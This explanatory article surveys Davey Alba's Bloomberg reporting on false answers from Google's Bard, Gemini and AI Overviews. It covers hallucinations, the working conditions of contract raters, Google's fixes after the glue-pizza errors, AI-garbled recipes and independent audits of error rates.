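# Davey Alba's Bloomberg reporting on accuracy failures in Google's generative AI products

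## The reporter, Google's AI products and why they make mistakes

Davey Alba is a technology reporter for Bloomberg News. Since early 2023 she has written, sometimes with colleagues, about false answers from Google's generative AI (software that creates text or images on request). The early stories are about Bard, the chatbot that Google opened to the public in March 2023 and renamed Gemini in February 2024. The later ones are about AI Overviews, the summaries that a language model writes above the links in Google Search.

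Alba covered misinformation before she covered Google's AI products. Her BuzzFeed News investigation of how Rodrigo Duterte, then president of the Philippines, used Facebook to fuel a drug war won a Livingston Award, a US prize for journalists under 35, according to her Pulitzer Center profile, *Davey Alba*. She then spent almost three years at The New York Times, explaining how false stories spread online and how they affect society. Bloomberg hired her in March 2022. *Bloomberg hires Alba from NY Times to cover Google, Big Tech* (Roush, 2022) reprints the staff memo, which mentions her interest in how companies like Google affect political and cultural discourse. She was due to start in May. Six months later, Google's rival OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Google, which had mostly ranked what other people wrote, began rushing out products that generated answers.

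These are Bloomberg's main stories on the subject:

| Date | Subject | Reporters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2023 | Google's order to put generative AI into its main products within months | Julia Love and Alba |
| 4 April 2023 | A test of Bard on 100 known falsehoods by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites | No names on the reprints |
| 19 April 2023 | Employees' warnings about Bard before its release | Alba (byline missing from the archived copy) |
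| 12 July 2023 | The contract workers who rated Bard's answers | Alba |
| 11 October 2023 | An invitation-only chat where Bard's makers discussed its faults | Alba |
| 7 April 2025 | Website owners who lost visitors after AI Overviews arrived | No names on the reprints |
| May 2025 | Google's decision not to give publishers options in AI search | Alba and Julia Love |
| 25 November 2025 | AI-written recipes before Thanksgiving | Alba and Carmen Arroyo |

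Most of the bylines come from two author pages, Fortune's *Davey Alba* and NDTV's *Davey Alba*. Her link to the story about employees' warnings comes from the public radio station KCRW, which had her on air to discuss it and lists the segment on its own page, *Davey Alba*. The reprints of the NewsGuard story and the one about lost visitors carry only an agency credit, so they don't show who worked on them with her.

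Bloomberg also works as a news agency, and outlets that reprint its stories often write their own headlines. A loaded word in a reprint's headline is therefore poor evidence of how Alba or Bloomberg framed a story, and the body text is much more reliable. Fortune ran the October 2023 story as *Google insiders are slamming Bard for not being worth it* (Alba, 2023), while Bloomberg Tax, one of Bloomberg's own sites, ran it as *Even Google Insiders Are Questioning Bard AI Tool’s Usefulness* (2023). In the text, Google staff "openly debate" the tool and some question whether it justifies the resources, which is much milder than "slamming". The NewsGuard story ran in Malaysia as The Star's *Google’s Bard writes convincingly about known conspiracy theories* (2023) and in South Africa as TechCentral's *Google’s Bard AI readily spews conspiracy theory nonsense* (2023), with the same opening sentence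 under both headlines.

### How a language model comes to write false sentences

Bard, ChatGPT and AI Overviews all run on large language models, which are programs trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. That text includes news articles, social media posts and other internet sources, according to Bloomberg's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023).

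The program handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. In training, an automatic procedure compares those probabilities with the token that actually followed, then adjusts the program's internal numbers so that this token would get a slightly higher probability next time. The procedure repeats this an immense number of times. To answer a question, the program computes the probabilities for the next token, picks one, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats these steps until the answer is complete.

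A language model predicts likely text without checking whether it is true. Max Kreminski, an AI researcher at Santa Clara University, explained in the NewsGuard story that models learn to predict in a "content-agnostic" way, whether the words imply something true, false or nonsensical, and that developers only afterwards adjust them to suppress harmful output. The likely continuation is often true because people write many true sentences. Prediction works very well for a fact that thousands of pages repeat. It works worse where few people have written about the subject, where many have repeated the same mistake, or where a true sentence and a false one differ by only a word or two.

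Google itself supplied a famous early example. In February 2023, in promotional material for Bard, the chatbot stated that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. The Very Large Telescope in Chile had done that in 2004. The news agency Reuters reported the error, so this was not one of Alba's finds. Webb did take *its own* first picture of such a planet in 2022, and a sentence announcing that would sit very close to the false one. Whether Bard's error arose that way is a guess, but it is the sort of slip that word prediction makes easy, because the vocabulary, the grammar and the tone all come out right and only the fact is wrong. (Journalists can manage it too. Fortune (2023) moved the demonstration to March and attached the year 2005 to a telescope that launched in December 2021.)

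A falsehood that a model makes up and presents as fact is usually called a "hallucination". Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, conceded on the television programme *60 Minutes* in April 2023 that such errors were to be expected. "No one in the field has yet solved the hallucination problems," he said, according to Fortune.

These mistakes are hard for a reader to notice because the prose gives no warning. A person who is unsure of a date tends to hesitate or hedge, but a model can state a wrong date in the same even tone as a right one. Alba (2023) opens *Google’s Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* with this trait, writing that Bard will answer a question about pandas in zoos quickly and "with a surfeit of confidence". Longer answers are also more likely to contain a mistake. As a hypothetical example, if a model got each fact right 98% of the time and its errors were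 independent, an answer containing ten facts would be entirely correct only about 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82).

Companies try to reduce the error rate after the basic training. They add guardrails, which are rules and further training meant to stop harmful or false answers, and they pay people known as raters to score sample answers. These measures change which continuations the model is likely to produce, but it still writes by prediction.

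### How a search summary goes wrong

AI Overviews search for web pages before generating text. Google (2024) explained in a blog post, two weeks after announcing the US launch, that its ordinary ranking systems first look through its web index for high-quality pages relevant to the query. A customised language model then writes a summary, which appears with links to pages. Google's stated aim is to show only information that top web results support. For this reason, the company said, AI Overviews "generally" do not hallucinate in the way other language-model products might. It said their errors usually occur because the system misinterprets the query, misses a nuance of language on a page, or finds little good material.

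Including the text of a good page in the model's input is a sound idea because the most likely next words are then often the page's own. The model can take a date or dosage directly from the page instead of relying on an imprecise mix of training text. But it still predicts the words of its answer, so Google's qualifier "generally" is important. Adding the page also introduces failures that a chatbot relying only on its training would not have.

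A summary can still contain something invented. The Star's *Google AI search shift leaves website makers feeling ‘betrayed’* (2025) reports that Morgan McBride, who runs the home-improvement site Charleston Crafted, told Bloomberg that year that Google's AI may recommend specific products that do not exist. McBride has a stake in the matter, since she has lost more than 70% of her traffic from Google, and the story names no product. The AI may also have repeated an error from a web page. But if she is right, the summary recommended something that no reliable source could have supported.

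AI summaries can also garble accurate source pages. The recipes story, reprinted by Fortune as *AI slop recipes are taking over the internet*, describes what happened to a Christmas cake recipe by the food blogger Eb Gargano. She found an AI version, assembled from parts of her recipe and other people's, that told readers to bake a 6-inch cake for three to four hours at 320°F (160°C). "You'd end up with charcoal!" she said. The AI may have combined the baking time for a large cake with the size of a small tin, though that is an inference from the result. Proof News' *Lessons From Google’s AI Mistakes* describes a related but subtler error, in which the summary accurately restates the answer to a different question. Proof News thought this type was the most likely to fool people, because nothing about it looks odd.

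The remaining mistakes occur when the system accurately summarizes a bad page. Ranking systems find pages that are relevant to a query, but as the search researcher Chirag Shah said in Domus' *How's Google's AI-powered search, Overviews, performing?* (2024), "Just because it's relevant doesn't mean it's right". Domus gives the example of a technical manual with several editions. All of them match the query, but only one is current, and the system may produce a single answer from the wrong one, whereas a page of links would have let the reader compare them. In May 2024, Google suggested putting glue on pizza and eating rocks because its system had drawn on jokes.

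An outsider often cannot tell which of these things caused a wrong summary. Proof News complained that Google tends to put several links at the bottom of a long block of text, which makes it unclear where each statement came from. The cake recipe could be a garbled version of a page or an accurate copy of a bad recipe. A reporter can therefore use a screenshot to prove that an answer was wrong, but seldom to prove why. Google can look inside its own system, which gives its explanation of the 2024 errors an advantage, but that explanation also has the drawback of coming from the company that made them.

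### From ChatGPT to AI Overviews

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Google had done much of the research behind such software but had no competing consumer product. Employees told Bloomberg that the company had been cautious about the technology's power and the ethics of putting it into search. In December, that caution gave way to an internal alarm, or "code red", which The New York Times reported that month.

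Love and Alba reported in March 2023 on what this meant in practice. The Decoder's *ChatGPT success unsettles Google*, which draws on their story, says that generative AI had to go into every major Google service with more than a billion users within months. The blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2023) noted that they compared the directive to Google's 2011 push to add social features to its products to compete with Facebook, which led to the failed network Google+. The blog also said that Google had ordered *ChatGPT* to be built into its products. ChatGPT belongs to OpenAI, so this is almost certainly an error in the blog's second-hand account.

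Someone at Google declared a code red, but it is less clear who. Many outlets named Pichai. He denied it to the journalist Casey Newton, who mentions the denial in Platformer's *How Google is making up for lost time*, and Search Engine Journal quotes him as saying, "did I issue a code red? No." He said other people had probably sent emails declaring one, and he confirmed that he was pressing teams to move urgently. Bloomberg's wording in April 2023, that "senior leadership" decreed the code red, is consistent with his account.

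Google presented Bard in February 2023, with the telescope error in its promotion, and within weeks it had also promised generative AI features for YouTube, its office software and its health-care business. On 21 March it opened Bard to the public as an experiment, over the objections of some employees who had tried it. Pichai warned at the time that "things will go wrong", and Prakash (2023) noted in *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai said the Bard chatbot would make mistakes* that Bard was soon calling Google a monopoly and asking the government to break it up. At its annual developer conference in May, Google dropped the waiting list, extended Bard to 180 countries and territories, and showed an experimental version of search with an AI-written answer at the top.

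In February 2024 Google renamed its Bard chatbot Gemini, after the newer models it ran on. Since then "Gemini" has meant both the chatbot and a family of language models, so a report of an error "in Gemini" can refer to either. That May, Google released AI Overviews to all US users. Mistakes could now reach people who were only searching Google as usual and had good reason to expect accurate information, which Google's own post said people expect from Search. Chatbot users had at least chosen to ask a chatbot, and Bard came with disclaimers about its limits.

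In the spring of 2026, Google went further and announced a redesign of search that will overshadow the page of blue links, with a search bar "completely reimagined" around AI. The Bloomberg columnist Olson (2026) reported in *Google's AI Shift Is Causing a Collective Freak-Out* that the company called it the biggest such change in more than 25 years.

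## The people who checked and doubted Bard's answers, July to October 2023

In July 2023, Alba reported on people outside Google who graded Bard's answers. Google used thousands of contract workers for this, employed by firms such as the data-labeling company Appen and the consulting company Accenture. Alba's story drew on six people who were doing the work at the time, most of them anonymous because they feared for their jobs, and on the workers' written instructions, which Bloomberg published with the story.

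### What a rater did

Workers said that AI tasks began to arrive in January 2023, two months before Bard opened to the public. Raters saw a prompt with one or more model-written answers, and sometimes had to compare two. One Appen worker had to rate the helpfulness and relevance of two answers about the latest news on Florida's ban on gender-affirming care. In other tasks, raters judged whether an answer contained verifiable evidence.

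Raters judged helpfulness using six-point guidelines covering, among other things, how specific, fresh and coherent the answer was. They also had to make sure it contained nothing harmful or offensive and no "inaccurate, deceptive, or misleading information". To check for misleading content, they could rely on what they already knew or a "quick web search". According to the guidelines, they did not "need to perform a rigorous fact check" when assessing helpfulness. Some deadlines were as short as three minutes. Raters could communicate with Google only by adding a comment to each task.

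A rater probably could not do all of this at once. Keeping out inaccurate information means checking facts, and a hurried search is likely to miss a wrong number that looks plausible.

One worked example in the instructions dealt with this conflict. In an answer to "Who is Michael Jackson?", the model dated the film *Moonwalker* to 1983, although it came out in 1988. The comment for raters described the date as "verifiably incorrect" but "minor in the context of answering the question", so an answer could count as helpful even if it contained a known error.

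That is defensible for a rating of *helpfulness*. Someone who asks who Michael Jackson was mostly wants to know that he was a singer, and a rater should probably prefer a good short biography with one wrong date to a correct sentence that explains nothing. But Alex Hanna, a former Google AI ethicist who directs research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, told Alba that this would lead to tools that seem to give correct details but do not. Hanna also counted the date among the "main facts", which is a stretch, but the objection doesn't depend on it. A reader who knows that Jackson was a singer and sees that Bard got this right has no reason to suspect the date.

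Another example in the instructions, with higher stakes than a film date, concerned the evidence a rater could use to determine the right dosages of lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure. Raters said that they assessed such subjects without specific expertise. The example supports their claim that the work included high-stakes medical answers, but it doesn't show that anyone approved a wrong dose, and Alba's story contains no such case. It counts slightly in Google's favour, because here the instructions did direct raters to evidence. The story doesn't give the deadline for that task, so it's unclear whether raters had time to use the evidence.

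Some contractors wrote answers instead of rating them. Accenture workers on the Bard project might write a Shakespearean-style poem about dragons one day and debug computer code the next. Their job was to file as many responses as possible.

The raters also saw some strange output. In response to a request for words that could be made from the letters k, e, g, a, o, g and w, one answer listed "wagon" and then "WOKE" 42 times. Another answer opened with a phrase about a knowledge cutoff in September 2021, which is associated with OpenAI's GPT-4. Google said that it did not train Bard on ChatGPT data. The raters didn't know where the answers came from, and part of their job was to find bad answers before users saw them, so these examples are poor evidence of what Bard showed the public.

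### How much a rating could change

Google told Alba that some workers who worried about accuracy may have been rating tone, presentation or other qualities instead. That reasonably answers part of the story, since the guidelines' line that raters didn't need to do a rigorous fact check applied to helpfulness. But under the guidelines, raters also had to look for inaccurate and misleading information, so accuracy was at least part of their job.

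The company also said that ratings "don't directly impact the output of our models" and were only one of the ways it promoted accuracy. Ratings can still affect a model's output indirectly. In a common method of training chatbots, a company collects people's judgments of many answers, trains a second program to predict those judgments, and then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score well with the second program. Thousands of ratings together can greatly change what the chatbot writes, even though no single rating does. A company can also use ratings only to measure a model and train it on other data.

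Google's statement fits either use, although Google also said that the sliding scale gave "more precise feedback to improve these models". If ratings like the Michael Jackson one were used in training, they would have rewarded the model for a useful biography and barely penalised it for the date.

Using many raters reduces some mistakes. If each rater picked the more accurate of two answers 70% of the time, and their mistakes were independent, a majority of nine would be right about 90% of the time. But if each rater has three minutes and an error takes ten to find, they will all tend to miss it, and adding more raters won't help much. Alba's story doesn't establish how many people rated each answer or how Google combined their scores.

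The documents are good evidence of how contractors had to judge answers, but much weaker evidence of Bard's final accuracy. They contain no error rate for the public chatbot. Only Google could have tested whether rushed ratings made Bard worse, by comparing it with a version developed with slower, more expert ratings.

### Stackhouse's letter

Pay started at as little as $14 an hour. Ed Stackhouse, an Appen worker who had been a Google rater for ten years, put his wage at $14.50 in a union press release, *Statement from Ed Stackhouse, Google rater, AI worker* (Stackhouse, 2023). He said that his daughter earned more at a fast-food restaurant, and that raters often had two or three minutes for a task that took ten minutes to verify.

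In May 2023, Stackhouse wrote to Congress that the speed of the work could make Bard a "faulty" and "dangerous" product. The next month Appen dismissed him and five other raters, citing "business conditions". The workers found this abrupt because they had just received emails offering bonuses for longer hours. The Alphabet Workers Union filed charges with the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that enforces workers' right to organise, and announced them in *Workers Behind Google Search & Bard Results Illegally Fired for Speaking Out* (2023). It named Google and Appen as joint employers. All six got their jobs back before the end of June and, according to Stackhouse, received back pay. The bonus emails make the business explanation look weak, but the reinstatement doesn't prove retaliation, and Appen did not answer Alba's questions.

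Stackhouse and his colleagues wanted better pay, and warning about dangerous AI was a good way to draw attention to that demand. This is a reason for some caution about their predictions, but less reason to doubt their description of the tasks, which the documents partly confirm. Stackhouse said that an automated system flagged people for working too slowly, but Google denied that AI flagged them for exceeding time targets.

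On working conditions, Google replied that it "is simply not the employer of any of these workers" and that its suppliers set the raters' pay, hours and tasks. This addresses legal responsibility but does little to address the worry about quality, because the ratings were for Google's products no matter who paid the raters.

*‘Incredibly suspicious’: A union is accusing Google of violating labor law* (Alba and Eidelson, August 2023) covered job cuts among Accenture staff on the Google Help team, whose work had included improving answers in search and the chatbot. Google said it did not control their employment terms. In April 2026, the NLRB ruled that Google and Accenture Flex were joint employers of writers and design analysts and had to bargain with the union, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Can Challenge Joint Employer Status After NLRB Ruling* (2026). The ruling, which Google is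 contesting in court, doesn't cover Appen's raters.

### The Discord chat

Alba's story of 11 October was about an invitation-only forum that Google and the chat platform Discord ran for heavy users of Bard. Bard's managers, designers and engineers also posted there. Two participants shared details of the discussions from July to October, and Bloomberg reviewed dozens of messages.

Dominik Rabiej, a senior product manager for Bard, wrote in July that his rule of thumb for large language models (LLMs) was "not to trust LLM output unless I can independently verify it". He hoped to get Bard to the point where people could trust it, but it wasn't there yet. He suggested limiting its use to creative work and brainstorming, and thought coding was a good use too, because programmers inevitably find out whether the code works. In August, Cathy Pearl, who led work on Bard's user experience, asked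 "what are LLMs truly useful for, in terms of helpfulness?" and answered "TBD!"

Tris Warkentin, a director of product management, was more upbeat. He wrote that reducing hallucination was one of the team's key measures of success and that Bard had "improved quite a bit since launch". The quoted message gives no figures, so it is unclear how large the improvement was or how Google measured it. When a user asked why Google relied on underpaid and overworked people to refine Bard, Warkentin defended the use of contractors and called human refinement "critical". This seems slightly at odds with Google's assurance in July that ratings worked indirectly, though he may have meant other kinds of human input.

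Google had good reason to call the debate a "routine and unsurprising" part of product development. Staff were not hiding their doubts from customers, since Google had sent thousands of invitations to users outside the company on 10 July. By October the forum had almost 9,000 members. Bard also carried a public notice that it "may display inaccurate or offensive information". A product manager who tells heavy users to check the output is giving them sensible advice.

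Still, Rabiej went further than the notice. A user could accept that Bard "may display inaccurate information" and trust most of its answers anyway, whereas his rule was to trust none without checking. Having to check each answer removes much of the convenience of asking a chatbot a factual question. His rule is also hard to reconcile with Google's decision in September to connect Bard to Gmail, Docs and Maps, where people would use it for more than brainstorming. His remark is good evidence that a senior person on the product thought it unreliable for facts, but not that he thought Google should withdraw it.

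The quoted messages give less support to the story's broader claim that some staff questioned whether the enormous resources were worth it. Pearl asked about usefulness. A user complained about "staggering resource costs", and Pearl expressed hope in reply that models would come to need fewer resources. Bloomberg may have seen blunter messages that it didn't print. Alba also reported that most of the discussion was cheerleading for Bard and AI, and that Google employees corrected users who credited the chatbot with abilities it lacked.

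### The double-check button

Google's practical response to the problem was to change Bard's "Google it" button, which at launch had sent the user's query to the search engine. Pinsky (2023) explained the change, made on 19 September 2023, in *Bard can now connect to your Google apps and services*. When the user pressed the button, Bard now searched for web content that supported or contradicted each statement in its finished answer. It then highlighted phrases, which the user could click to see what Search had found.

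Platformer's *How Google taught AI to doubt itself* describes a test of Bard's check on its own answer about the band Radiohead. Many sentences turned green, and these were correct as far as the writer knew. One sentence, which said the band had won nine Brit Awards, turned brown (Google calls the colour orange). Radiohead has never won a Brit Award. Jack Krawczyk, a senior product director, told Platformer that Google might have made "the first language model that admits it has made a mistake". He said that Bard didn't run the check automatically because many answers, such as poems and draft emails, don't need one.

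The colours were a weaker check on accuracy than they seemed. By May 2024, a Google help page explained that green meant Search had found content "likely similar" to the statement, and that the link provided was not necessarily the source of the answer. A falsehood repeated on many websites could presumably be marked green. Orange meant Search had found either different content or nothing relevant, so a true but obscure fact could get the same colour as an invention. Rabiej oversimplified this in the chat by saying that orange marked "stuff that is probably not correct".

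The check also did not cover answers that drew on connected apps such as Gmail. Google had launched those connections on the same day as the button. Platformer asked Bard for the oldest email in a 20-year correspondence and got one from 2021. In the Discord chat, the official Bard account admitted that the chatbot could make things up when summarising emails, and told people to go back to the sources. By October 2026, the help page was titled *View related sources from Gemini Apps*. It described a button for viewing sources and no longer mentioned double-checking.

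### Raters after Bard

Reporting by other outlets suggests that the problems in Alba's July story continued after Google renamed Bard Gemini. Much of it concerns GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary whose workers rate Gemini's answers. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* recounts a December 2024 TechCrunch report that GlobalLogic had stopped letting raters skip prompts when they lacked critical expertise, for example in coding or mathematics. Instead, they had to rate the parts they understood and add a note about what they didn't. Google said that this need not affect accuracy, since a person without the expertise can still give useful feedback on formatting. That is true as long as whoever uses the rating takes the note into account.

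The Guardian's investigation of September 2025, which Tangermann summarises in *It Turns Out That Google's AI Is Being Trained by an Army*, found similar problems with how medical answers were checked. Raters with no special expertise had to verify answers on subjects such as astrophysics and medicine, often to tight deadlines. One described pressure to work faster on material about chemotherapy for bladder cancer. She pictured someone newly diagnosed with the disease "googling what I'm editing". The raters earned $16 to $21 an hour, more than at Appen. As with the lisinopril example, this is evidence about the checking, and it doesn't establish that a wrong answer about chemotherapy reached a patient.

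The Alphabet Workers Union and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. Among those who had an estimated time for each task, more than half felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. Of all respondents, 87% said they regularly got tasks for which they lacked adequate training. The union was campaigning for these workers and the survey was not limited to Google's contractors, so the percentages may not hold for Google's raters as a whole. But they make it less likely that Alba's six sources were exceptions.

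Google has kept to much the same defence, telling both Engadget and the Guardian that ratings help measure how well its systems work but do not directly affect its algorithms. Some contractors did more than rate answers, however. *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) profiles Ricardo Levario, a former schoolteacher who joined GlobalLogic in May 2023 as one of its first 25 "super raters". Levario often rewrote the AI's answers himself, and he drafted detailed instructions used to train Google's products.

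## AI-written answers in Google Search, 2024 to 2025

Google launched AI Overviews to all US users in mid-May 2024. Within about a week, people were sharing screenshots of summaries that recommended eating rocks and sticking cheese to pizza with "non-toxic glue". A Google spokesperson told the BBC that these were "isolated examples", according to OODA Loop's *Glue pizza and eat rocks*. Social media users posted the best-known examples, and other outlets traced them. No story by Alba about them has come to light from May or June 2024. Alba's main work on AI Overviews came in 2025.

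### Where the glue and the rocks came from

The glue suggestion came from a joke on Reddit, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday (2024), and Google's account matches this. Digital Trends noted that Reddit had recently signed a $60 million deal to let Google train models on its content, and said it was easy to connect the two, but the deal may have had nothing to do with it. AI Overviews look up web pages when someone searches, and people had been finding Reddit threads through Google for years.

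The advice to eat a rock a day came from an article in The Onion, a satirical newspaper. A geological software company had republished it on its website. Google said that practically nobody had searched for "How many rocks should I eat?" before the screenshots spread, and that hardly any serious pages deal with the question. So the system linked to one of the few pages that addressed it. Someone reading the article in The Onion would probably have recognized the joke at once, but the summary repeated the advice without that context.

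Google said that the odd answers were generally for uncommon queries, and that some people seemed to be making up nonsensical searches to produce errors. That is a fair response to the question about eating rocks, but it doesn't cover the Associated Press's question about which wild mushrooms are safe to eat. Mary Catherine Aime, a mycologist at Purdue University, found the answer mostly correct but said that it left out information whose absence could be "sickening or even fatal". For example, it listed solid white flesh as a feature to look for in puffballs, but many potentially deadly lookalikes also have it. After Google announced its fixes, the Associated Press asked again and got a different answer, which Aime still called "problematic".

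The test was tiny, with only two answers and one expert. I am still much more worried by the mushroom advice than by the glue advice, because few people will put glue on a pizza, but a beginner can't tell that a warning about puffballs is missing.

Some of the worst screenshots were fakes. Google said it had never produced the answers shown about leaving dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant or depression, and it encouraged anyone who saw one of these screenshots to run the search themselves. But failing to reproduce an answer doesn't prove that someone forged it, because the summaries vary from one search to the next and Google was removing bad ones as they came to light.

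### The fixes, and a figure that is not an error rate

Liz Reid, who had become head of Google Search that March, wrote in the blog post that Google had made more than a dozen technical changes. It improved its detection of nonsensical queries, limited the use of satire, and relied less on user-written content where that could mislead. It also stopped showing summaries for some queries where they had not been helpful, and tightened its rules for health queries.

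On 12 June, Fortune (2024) was still calling the glue advice a "persistent recommendation". Google also seems to have shown AI Overviews less often. The search-marketing firm BrightEdge found them on 11% of searches at the start of June and under 7% at the end, according to TechRadar's *Is your search getting better?*. Showing fewer summaries is a sensible way to reduce mistakes, but these figures don't establish why the share fell.

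Reid also wrote in the post that Google had found a content-policy violation on fewer than one in every 7 million unique queries with an AI Overview. Google was counting summaries with "potentially harmful, obscene, or otherwise violative" information, not all summaries with errors. Some false claims counted, such as an overview's claim that Barack Obama was a Muslim president, which Google removed as a policy violation. Most ordinary mistakes, such as giving the wrong year for a battle, presumably didn't. The figure also leaves out any violations Google failed to find, and because it covers unique queries, a bad answer to a popular search would presumably count once, however many people saw it.

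Google said that in its tests, the accuracy of AI Overviews was "on par with" that of featured snippets, an older feature that shows key information from a web page. The post gave no accuracy percentage for either.

Reid later told staff it was important not to "hold back features just because there might be occasional problems", according to a CNBC report cited in Goodwin's *Head of Google Search*. She wanted Google to take risks thoughtfully, test extensively and fix what it missed. She also said Google now had to understand the quality of each passage, as well as that of the page and the site. The rocks example shows why this is difficult, since a geological software company would normally be a respectable source on rocks.

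### How Google became less cautious

Alba and Julia Love examined this change of attitude in a March 2025 *Bloomberg Businessweek* cover story, "Google Is Searching for an Answer to ChatGPT". They interviewed 21 current and former search executives and employees, most of whom requested anonymity, and more than two dozen other people in technology and media. A copy on the web forum Administrata includes much of the story's history of Google Search.

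In 2012, Google was preparing the Knowledge Graph, a database of facts that would let it answer some queries directly. After months of work, the company determined that the database was more than 95% accurate, a former employee said. Then the database produced incorrect information in an internal presentation, and executives refused to release it. Engineers eventually met the required standard, and the product came out that year. "They had the burden of, Google speaks the truth," said Arvind Jain, a former Google distinguished engineer.

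In 2021, the year before ChatGPT, Google's search team proposed a chatbot that would greet people on the results page and offer to answer their questions. Managers worried that the company's latest AI wasn't accurate enough and that direct answers would disrupt the business of mixing links with advertisements. The proposal did not go ahead. It is hard to know how much accuracy mattered, because the account comes from one former employee, and Bloomberg's *Googling in the ChatGPT Era*, a podcast in which Love and Alba discuss their story, puts more weight on the reluctance to disturb a product that made so much money. Olson reported in June 2026 that Google plans to put "conversational discovery ads" inside the AI answers.

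Shortly after ChatGPT came out, Google reassigned roughly a fifth of its search engineers, over 1,000 people, to work on generative AI. A former employee said the engineers had only vague instructions. Reid, who had come to search from Google Maps, already believed in releasing products early. She told the reporters that Google co-founder Sergey Brin had once pressed the Maps team to launch as soon as possible, and that he had been right because users' feedback was useful even before every flaw was fixed. One of the two reporters said on the podcast that AI Overviews were a sign that Google was "no longer so paranoid and afraid about making mistakes".

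Several of these anecdotes come from a single former employee, but Reid's remarks to staff support the overall account. The story is less useful on the errors themselves. The podcast's narrator says AI in search has "generated a lot of errors and continues to do so to this day", but gives no count or example.

The feature also treats Google's old caution partly as a failing. It describes "inertia" and engineers whose morale suffered because releasing anything was so hard. Siegler, in *The Post-Search Google*, concluded from it that Google had been too timid, though he had spent 11 years at the company's venture fund and had argued this before. The Knowledge Graph doesn't fit that view well. Executives saw a wrong answer, sent the product back and released it within the year, so the extra care seems to have caused little delay.

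### Recipes

In November 2025, two days before Thanksgiving, Alba and Carmen Arroyo published a story about what AI answers meant for people who write for the web. They spoke to 22 food creators. The clearest error they reported was in the AI version of Eb Gargano's Christmas cake recipe, which gave a baking time long enough to burn the cake.

The story covers two easily confused problems, the first of which is Google's own summaries. The reprint in The Star presents the cake as an example. Search Engine Land's *Google and AI slop are ruining Thanksgiving for food bloggers* gives another from Adam Gallagher of the site Inspired Taste, who said that Google combined his ingredients with competitors' instructions, even when people searched for his site by name. Such a "Frankenstein recipe" can fail even though every line comes from a recipe that works, because the quantities and the method come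 from different recipes.

The other problem was that AI recipes Google didn't write were spreading on Pinterest, Facebook and Etsy. Some bloggers found AI-run websites that had copied their entire catalogues, with reworded instructions and synthetic pictures of their families. Google can be blamed for ranking such a site highly, but not for inventing its recipes. The two problems can overlap, since an AI Overview may summarise a page that another model wrote.

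Google replied that AI Overviews were "a helpful starting point" and that people still clicked through to real recipes. This addresses the complaint about traffic, which many creators said had fallen by 30% to 80%, but not the complaint about accuracy, because someone who follows a wrong baking time without clicking through will still ruin the cake. The creators compete with the summaries, so they have a reason to look for bad ones, and the story gives no indication of how many good ones they passed over. Search Engine Land's phrase "dangerously wrong" is also too strong for its examples, since a burnt cake only wastes ingredients.

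In December, Alba predicted in Nieman Lab's *In 2026, AI will outwrite humans* that AI-written content would outpace human writing during 2026, including in the "mainstream channels where people search, scroll, and learn". If she is right, AI Overviews will have more machine-written pages to draw on, along with any mistakes in them.

The early figures don't show such a takeover. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports an analysis by the marketing agency Graphite, which ran 55,400 English-language web pages through AI detectors. The share of new articles written mainly by AI reached 48% within two years of ChatGPT's release, then stayed near half from early 2025. The data end in March 2026 and exclude social media posts, so they test only part of the prediction. The prediction was also less bold than it sounds, because AI was already producing roughly as many articles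 as people were when she made it.

### How often the answers are wrong

These examples cannot establish an error rate, which requires asking many questions and marking every answer, including the correct ones. The AI start-up Oumi did this with AI Overviews at the request of The New York Times. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists mark chatbots' answers about the news. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a quiz on factual recall, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026).

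| Test | What it measured | Result for Google |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Oumi, October 2025 and February 2026 | Whether AI Overviews correctly answered short factual questions | 85% correct, then 91% |
| European Broadcasting Union and BBC, 2025 | Whether the Gemini chatbot's answers about news had a significant problem, including bad sourcing | 76% had one |
| Artificial Analysis, October 2026 | How often a model gave a wrong answer when it didn't have the right one | 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, 4% for Gemini 4 Argon |

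Oumi's study is the only one of these that tested Google Search. It used 4,326 questions from SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions that OpenAI compiled. Software ran each search, captured the AI overview and collected the passages it cited. Oumi then used OpenAI's GPT-5 to check whether the answer was correct, and a model of its own to check whether the cited passages supported each claim.

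As Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3 between the two rounds, the answers became more accurate but harder to check. The Decoder reports that the links failed to fully support 37% of the correct answers in the first round and 56% in the second. Together with the accuracy figures, this means the share of overviews that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54% to about 40%. That undercuts the advice in Google's help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, which warns that the feature "can and will make mistakes" and tells people to click the supporting links.

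Oumi calls a third of all claims "hallucinated", which is too strong. An unsupported claim can still be true, and Oumi's judge checked claims only against the passages that Google had highlighted, so the support may have been elsewhere on the page. The accuracy figure can miss errors because it covers only the answer to the question asked. An overview could get that right, add a false sentence, and still count as correct.

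Google told the Times that the study had "serious holes". It objected that SimpleQA contains wrong reference answers and doesn't resemble what people search for, and said it preferred its own checked version. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on the two sets are within about 3% of each other, which answers the first objection well but doesn't address the second. However, Google's preferred set is made up of about a quarter of SimpleQA's questions, so it is hardly more typical of real searches.

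Search Engine Land used the audit's results and Google's 5 trillion searches a year to estimate that tens of millions of answers an hour may be wrong. The arithmetic is right, since 9% of roughly 570 million searches an hour is about 51 million. But the estimate assumes that every search produces an AI Overview and that people's ordinary questions are as hard as SimpleQA's.

The 95% that wasn't good enough for the Knowledge Graph in 2012 is a former employee's recollection of an internal measurement, probably on much easier facts. Comparing it with the 91% therefore can't show that Google now accepts a lower standard.

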